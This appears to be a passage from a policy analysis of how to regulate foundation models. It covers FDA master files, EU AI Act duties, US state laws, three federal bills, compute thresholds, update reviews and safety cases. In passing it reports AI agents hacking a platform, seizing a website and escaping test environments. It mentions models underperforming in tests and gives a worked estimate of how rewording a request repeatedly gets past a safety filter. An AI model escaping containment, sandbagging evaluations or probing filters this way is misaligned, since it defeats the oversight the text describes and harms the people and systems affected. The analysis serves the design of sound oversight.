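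The file a supplier gives the FDA could contain more than the documents it provides in Europe, but the company that has to design the tests wouldn't see it. An FDA reviewer who reads that the model does badly on children's records might ask the company for results on children but not be free to explain why. In Europe, the company sees the supplier's documents before it starts building. Whatever it files with the FDA, a supplier could also give its customers the same information under a confidentiality agreement.

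Even with both sets of documents, the radiology company would still lack important evidence:

- How often the finished tool drops a "no", in typed and dictated reports, for adults and for children. The company has to measure this itself.
- How often radiologists catch the error. This depends on the screen, the workload and how far doctors have come to trust the tool.
- Whether the supplier trained the model on the company's test cases.
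- How the next version of the model will behave.

Overlap between the test data and the training data can noticeably inflate a model's score. Suppose 30 per cent of the test reports were in the training data, and the model gets 99 per cent of those right but only 94 per cent of new ones. It scores 95.5 per cent overall, so its error rate on new reports appears to be 4.5 per cent when it is really 6. Neither scheme clearly entitles the company to know whether a particular report was in the training data. The company can avoid the problem by testing on reports that doctors wrote after the model's training ended, or on records that never left the hospital.

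The maker also has to monitor the model after the sale. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* notes that monitoring may have to cover the underlying foundation model as well as the maker's own model. The FDA asked for ideas on how makers could use contracts or technical controls to detect a supplier's updates.

### Devices that regulators have already authorised

Several devices built on foundation models have reached the market without a master file, including Aidoc's triage software in the United States. Aidoc trained the foundation model itself, so it could examine and document the model in a way the radiology company can't. Each clearance covers a fixed list of findings, not the foundation model.

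The FDA also cleared a conversational product from UpDoc through a 510(k) in December 2025. Innolitics describes it as "conversation on the outside and a deterministic protocol on the inside", used under a clinician's supervision. The clearance covers only that narrow function, so UpDoc couldn't use it to sell a chatbot that makes its own medical decisions.

Prof. Valmed is a European example of a product built on an outside supplier's model, a version of ChatGPT. Its CE mark covers the product for its stated purpose, and another company that puts the same model in a different device cannot rely on that mark.

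It can be hard to tell which other devices contain a foundation model. Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* lists products whose public FDA summaries use only generic terms such as "machine learning". Tempus, which makes a listed heart-rhythm device, has published research on similar models. DeepHealth, which makes a breast-screening device, had announced a partnership to build on another company's foundation model. These are clues that the two devices contain foundation models, but not proof. If someone found a serious fault in a widely used model, hospitals couldn't work out from these summaries which of their devices used it.

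### Would the file help small companies?

Small companies have the most to gain from a master file. A large device maker can negotiate for information or train its own model, while a start-up usually has to accept the supplier's standard terms. One filing could serve many start-ups, and none would have to persuade the supplier to disclose secrets to it directly. The law firm ArentFox Schiff argues in *Beyond the Algorithm* that the FDA's growing demands over a product's lifetime favour well-funded companies. A shared file would offset some of that advantage.

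But the supplier would decide who may refer to the file. A model developer with its own health products could refuse permission to a competitor or charge heavily for it. The FDA could reduce this risk by encouraging suppliers to offer every device maker access on the same terms, although the programme is voluntary.

People may also read a master file as an endorsement. A supplier could advertise that its model is "on file with the FDA", and a hospital buyer could easily take this to mean that the agency had checked it. Device companies have to register their factories, and FDA rules already treat it as misleading to suggest that registration means official approval. The agency could adopt the same rule for master files.

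Even under that rule, a start-up might test less because it assumes the FDA knows the model well. The start-up can't read the file, so it can't tell whether the supplier tested anything relevant to radiology. A short public summary could give the model's exact version, the uses the supplier tested and those it didn't. Suppliers could publish this without revealing how they built the model, and the start-up would know which tests it still had to run.

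## Approving a foundation model before its release

A regulator could have a finished model tested, decide whether it is safe, and tell the developer whether it may be released. Neither a master file nor the documents that EU suppliers give their customers involves such a decision. Approving a model would be narrower than approving a technique, because the approval would cover only one trained model, whereas DO-333, the aviation standard for formal methods, covers any company's proofs.

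The reason to approve a foundation model before its release is that some harms, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons, don't depend on a particular product. Someone who wants that help can ask a general chatbot, or download a model and run it at home. No integrator submits these uses for assessment, so certifying deployed systems doesn't cover them.

A 2023 proposal from the Office of Sen. Blumenthal would have required companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models to get a license, on condition that they test the models before deployment. It didn't become law. Current rules in the EU and US states require developers to test their models or disclose how they manage the risks, but not to get permission before releasing a model.

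### What the EU requires of the most capable models

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations (single calculations, such as a multiplication) to train it. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold, or of learning that it will, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is just as capable as those above it.

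Article 55 gives the developer of such a model four extra duties:

- It must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make it do something harmful.
- It must assess systemic risks and reduce them.
- It must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
- It must protect the model, and the computers that hold it, against theft and attack.

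Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice must always consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Each company decides in advance how much risk it will accept, and normally sends the AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the market. Deadlines for first reporting an incident range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

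The developer doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to answer. If the office objects to what it reads, the Commission can demand more information, run its own tests on the model, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Since August 2026 it can also impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission would usually use these powers on a model that people already have, and if the developer has published the weights, withdrawing the model won't remove the copies people have downloaded.

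### State laws in the US

California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in 2025. The law applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold. Large developers must publish a safety framework, publish a report when they deploy a new or substantially modified model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. New York and Illinois have since passed laws built on the same elements, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance far beyond the state.

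*Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, points out that the state laws count a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident would cause the deaths, injuries or damage. California's damage threshold is $1 billion. If criminals used one model for 1,000 attacks that each caused $2 million in damage, the total would be $2 billion, but each attack would be far below the threshold.

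### Three federal bills

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to submit frontier models for a voluntary 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Three proposals in Congress would go further, but none had become law by early December.

The oldest proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, who had released an outline in November.

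*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table also draws on *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), which describes the July version of that bill.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
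|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers review | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for developers that spend more (July version) | A plan to release an advanced model | A plan to deploy a frontier model, even only inside the company |
| Who evaluates | Licensed private organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government staff based in the company |
| What the government can block | Dangerous models, through a court in the July version | Any release it hasn't approved | A release it finds unacceptably dangerous |
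| Updates | The developer reports substantial modifications, and the extra training counts towards 10²⁶ (July version) | Depends on when an update counts as a release | Depends on when an update counts as a deployment |

MONITOR is the only one of the three that Hashim and colleagues describe as a full licensing regime. They think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. They consider SAFE the strongest because it has binding safety standards and would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. SAFE would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. FRONTIER has no binding federal safety standards.

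A Senate draft in September would have let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes SAFE as a floor that states can build on.

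Under a licensing law like MONITOR, the model stays unreleased if nobody reaches a decision, so delay hurts the developer. Under the July version of FRONTIER, the release would go ahead unless somebody acted in time. If a verifier found a product too dangerous, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner op-ed in favour of the bill.

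A badly designed law could make things worse. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that a draft bill Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers might make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is today.

SAFE has a problem with timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. A developer that releases a model every two months would have released nine by then.

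### Government or private evaluators

The Washington Examiner op-ed argues for private verifiers because the necessary tests don't exist yet, and competing organisations might invent them faster than one agency could. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, likes the July version of FRONTIER because Congress wouldn't have to write technical standards that soon go out of date. Instead, verifiers would judge whether a very large developer has a framework that adequately reduces catastrophic risk if the company follows it properly.

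This approach is flexible, but much of it amounts to approving the developer. It resembles the FDA's Pre-Cert pilot, in which the agency found that studying a company couldn't replace all reviews of its products.

Private verifiers would also depend on very few customers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on an earlier blueprint, estimates that there are roughly five frontier developers. A verifier that works for all five could lose a fifth of its income by upsetting one. The institute suggests that with so few developers, government evaluators could be faster and more independent. It also warns that a mandatory review has force only if the agency has enough staff and tools to keep up with every release.

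Schiff's position combines elements of both approaches. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (September 2026), Schiff calls independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions. Monitors inside a company can see internal test results and talk to engineers, which an outside reviewer with a finished report can't do. But they may grow close to the people they monitor, so it matters who pays them and how long they stay.

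### Would drug-style approval work?

Carpenter and Ezell are sceptical of simply copying the FDA's approach to drugs. They argue that the product is hard to define, the harms are deeply uncertain, the risks can spread from one place to another, and many companies are involved in building and using a model.

Uncertainty makes it hard to say what a trial should measure. In a drug trial, researchers randomly give some patients the drug and count how many recover or fall ill. Researchers can run a similar trial to test whether a model helps novices grow a dangerous virus, using a harmless virus as a substitute. If 10 per cent of novices succeed without the model, the researchers need about 196 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 20 per cent with it. Nearly 400 people would have to spend weeks in a laboratory, and the developer might have a new model before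 they finished.

The result would also cover only that task and those people. It wouldn't show how much the model helps a trained virologist, or whether it can do something dangerous that nobody thought to test. Drugs can have unexpected effects too, but regulators know roughly where to look for them because a drug acts on a human body.

The regulator would also have to decide which variants of a model count as new products, since fine-tuning or added tools can change what the model does. Requiring approval for every variant would give the regulator far too much to review, but requiring it for none would let a developer get a weak version approved and add dangerous abilities later.

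Companies would change their behaviour before the regulator decided anything. Suppose testing costs $50 million and a release would earn $500 million. Applying is worthwhile only if the company thinks it has more than a 10 per cent chance of approval. If its own staff have found something alarming, it may not apply, and the rule will have kept a bad model off the market without a review. But the company might use the model internally, which a rule about releases doesn't cover. It might also keep the next training run just below the legal threshold.

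Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work, but think regulators could first learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better tests. Waiting is sensible if there is time to learn. If the first serious incident could be a catastrophe, it may be better to start with a crude approval process and improve it.

### Information and benefits

AI Now Institute's study of the FDA finds that the agency's power to make companies produce information is at least as important as its power to refuse approval. On this view, even an imperfect approval process would be useful, because developers would have to run tests and show the results to someone outside the company. The state laws require developers to disclose some of this information without needing approval, but developers largely choose what to test and how to describe it.

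AI Now also emphasises that the FDA checks both that a drug is safe and that it works. AI companies usually take the benefits of their models for granted, and a regulator that does the same will compare a documented risk with an assumed benefit. But a general model has thousands of uses, and nobody can run a trial for each. It is far easier to test whether the radiology tool saves time or catches more fractures. Regulators should therefore seek evidence of benefit mostly for finished products, although they could reasonably require a developer that wants to release a model with a serious known danger to explain what people would gain from it.

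### The case for regulating uses instead

Ebers and others would rather regulate what people do with AI than the models themselves. Their argument is strongest where the same ability does both harm and good. A model that finds flaws in software helps attackers break in and defenders repair their systems. Blocking it protects some people and leaves others exposed, and a regulator can't weigh those effects without looking at particular uses. Hacking is already a crime, so the law already covers the harmful use. Blocking a model in one country also achieves little if people can download an equally capable one from another.

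Laws against hacking work mainly after the damage is done, and only if the police can find the attacker. Certifying products doesn't help either, because criminals don't submit their systems for certification. The developer may therefore be the only party regulators can check in advance. Approval could also happen in stages, with security companies getting a new model a few months before everyone else to give them time to fix the flaws they find with it. The objection that attackers could use foreign models is harder to answer, and it means that national approval would delay attacks more than it would provide lasting protection.

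### Counting operations

The AI Act, California's law and the July version of FRONTIER all use computing power to decide which models matter. This is practical because a developer can predict the number of operations before training starts, when nobody knows yet what the model will be able to do. The number also stays the same if the model performs below its real ability in a test.

However, computing power is only a rough guide to capability. A developer with better algorithms can reach the same level with fewer operations.

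A law that reviewed only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would miss an equally capable model trained with slightly fewer. The July version of FRONTIER partly fixes this by counting any company that has trained even one model above the threshold as a frontier developer, but it would still not cover a newcomer that builds an equally capable model with fewer operations.

Counting later training toward the threshold of 10²⁶ operations doesn't help much. If a developer trains a model with 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations and then substantially modifies it with another 10²⁵, the total passes the threshold. But a model that starts at 2 × 10²⁵ could go through seven modifications of that size and still be below it.

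The EU's lower threshold would cover more of these models, but not for long if efficiency keeps improving. Suppose, for illustration, that each year developers need only a sixth as many operations to reach the same capability. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ next year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ the year after, well below the EU's threshold. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but it would then also cover many inefficient models that pose no unusual danger.

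A bill from the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) avoids the problem by defining a frontier model by what it can do. The definition covers any model, or combination of models, that performs well, or "could be modified" to perform well, at tasks that seriously endanger national security, the economy or public health. Capability is closer to what regulators care about, but somebody has to test a model to learn whether the law applies. A developer that wants to avoid a review has little reason to test thoroughly.

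The July version of FRONTIER also sorts developers by how much they and their affiliates have spent on AI development over the previous 36 months. Spending is easier to audit than capability, and it doesn't fall just because one model is cheap to train. A workable rule might combine the criteria. Every developer above a modest level of spending would run a short set of standard capability tests on each model, and a high score would trigger a full review. Computing power could remain as a backup criterion, since regulators can use it to learn in advance that a large model is coming.

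### A new model every two months

Developers release models often, so a regulator would have to review more than one at a time. Suppose five developers each release six models a year. If a review takes 30 days, as under the executive order, the regulator will have two or three under way at any time. If it takes 151 days, the median for a 510(k) in 2024, the regulator will have about 12 under way, and each developer will have finished two newer models before the regulator decides on the first.

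Reviewing everything in full is therefore unrealistic. The regulator could adapt the FDA's predetermined change control plan and authorise a model together with a range of updates. An update might go out without a new review if its scores on tests of hacking and weapons knowledge exceed the approved model's by no more than a set margin. As with medical devices, the developer would have to compare each update with the version that had the full review, not only with the previous update.

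An update can weaken a model's refusals as well as raise its capabilities, so the same short tests would also have to check whether people can get dangerous help from it. Hashim and colleagues don't describe how MONITOR or SAFE would handle updates, which will largely determine whether either regime is practical.

### Harm before the release

A review at release comes too late for some risks. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reported that in 2026 AI agents from OpenAI hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and others took over a German website and used it as a message board. Jacobs' office complains of models that break out of test environments and attack other companies' systems. Requiring approval before a model is sold doesn't control what it does while its developer is still testing it. Thieves could also steal a model before regulators have seen it.

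In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam proposed adding containment rules to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). SAFE deals with part of the problem by requiring tests before a company uses a model internally. But testing a model requires running it, so the first check must cover the test conditions, such as whether the computers have any internet connection.

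Drug law already requires approval in steps. A company in the United States needs the FDA's agreement before it first gives a new drug to people, long before it applies to sell it. An AI regulator could similarly check containment before the first tests, the results of those tests before staff start using the model, and the full evidence before the public gets it. Each step would add delay, but it would also stop a dangerous model earlier.

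Developers can also use an unreleased model to help build the next one. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill that responds to the statement, would have CAISI track how far AI systems carry out AI research on their own. SAFE would go further and let CAISI require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use this power to ban fully automated AI research.

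### What a developer could submit

If nobody can prescribe the right tests in advance, a regulator could ask the developer for a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. The developer breaks that claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Companies have long written safety cases for railways, nuclear plants and military aircraft.

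Suppose a developer claims that offering its new model as an online service won't significantly help anyone shut down a power grid. It might support the claim with three arguments:

- Specialists with tools, fine-tuning and several agents couldn't get the model to produce a workable plan.
- Even if the model can produce one, a filter blocks 99 per cent of such requests.
- Outsiders can't copy the weights, so they can't remove the filter.

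A reviewer can then challenge each argument. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting past the filter, someone who rewords a request 100 times has about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one version through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). The filter is therefore weak evidence by itself. If the company closes an account after five attempts and the user can't open another, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. The safety case then relies on the company's identity checks, so the reviewer knows to examine them.

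The structure also helps with updates. If the developer makes the model better at programming, the first argument needs new evidence, while the evidence that outsiders can't copy the weights may still hold. If the developer wants to publish the weights, the last two arguments fail completely. A regulator could therefore approve the model only as an online service, much as a medical tool is qualified for a particular context of use.

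Safety cases have a poor record when people write them to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case should have revealed the danger. The people who prepared it assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the work largely as paperwork.

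An AI developer under pressure to release a model could do the same, especially if its previous models caused no disaster. A regulator could guard against this by giving a separate team access to the model and paying it to write the case against release. Reviewers could then compare the two arguments instead of having to find every omission in the developer's version themselves.
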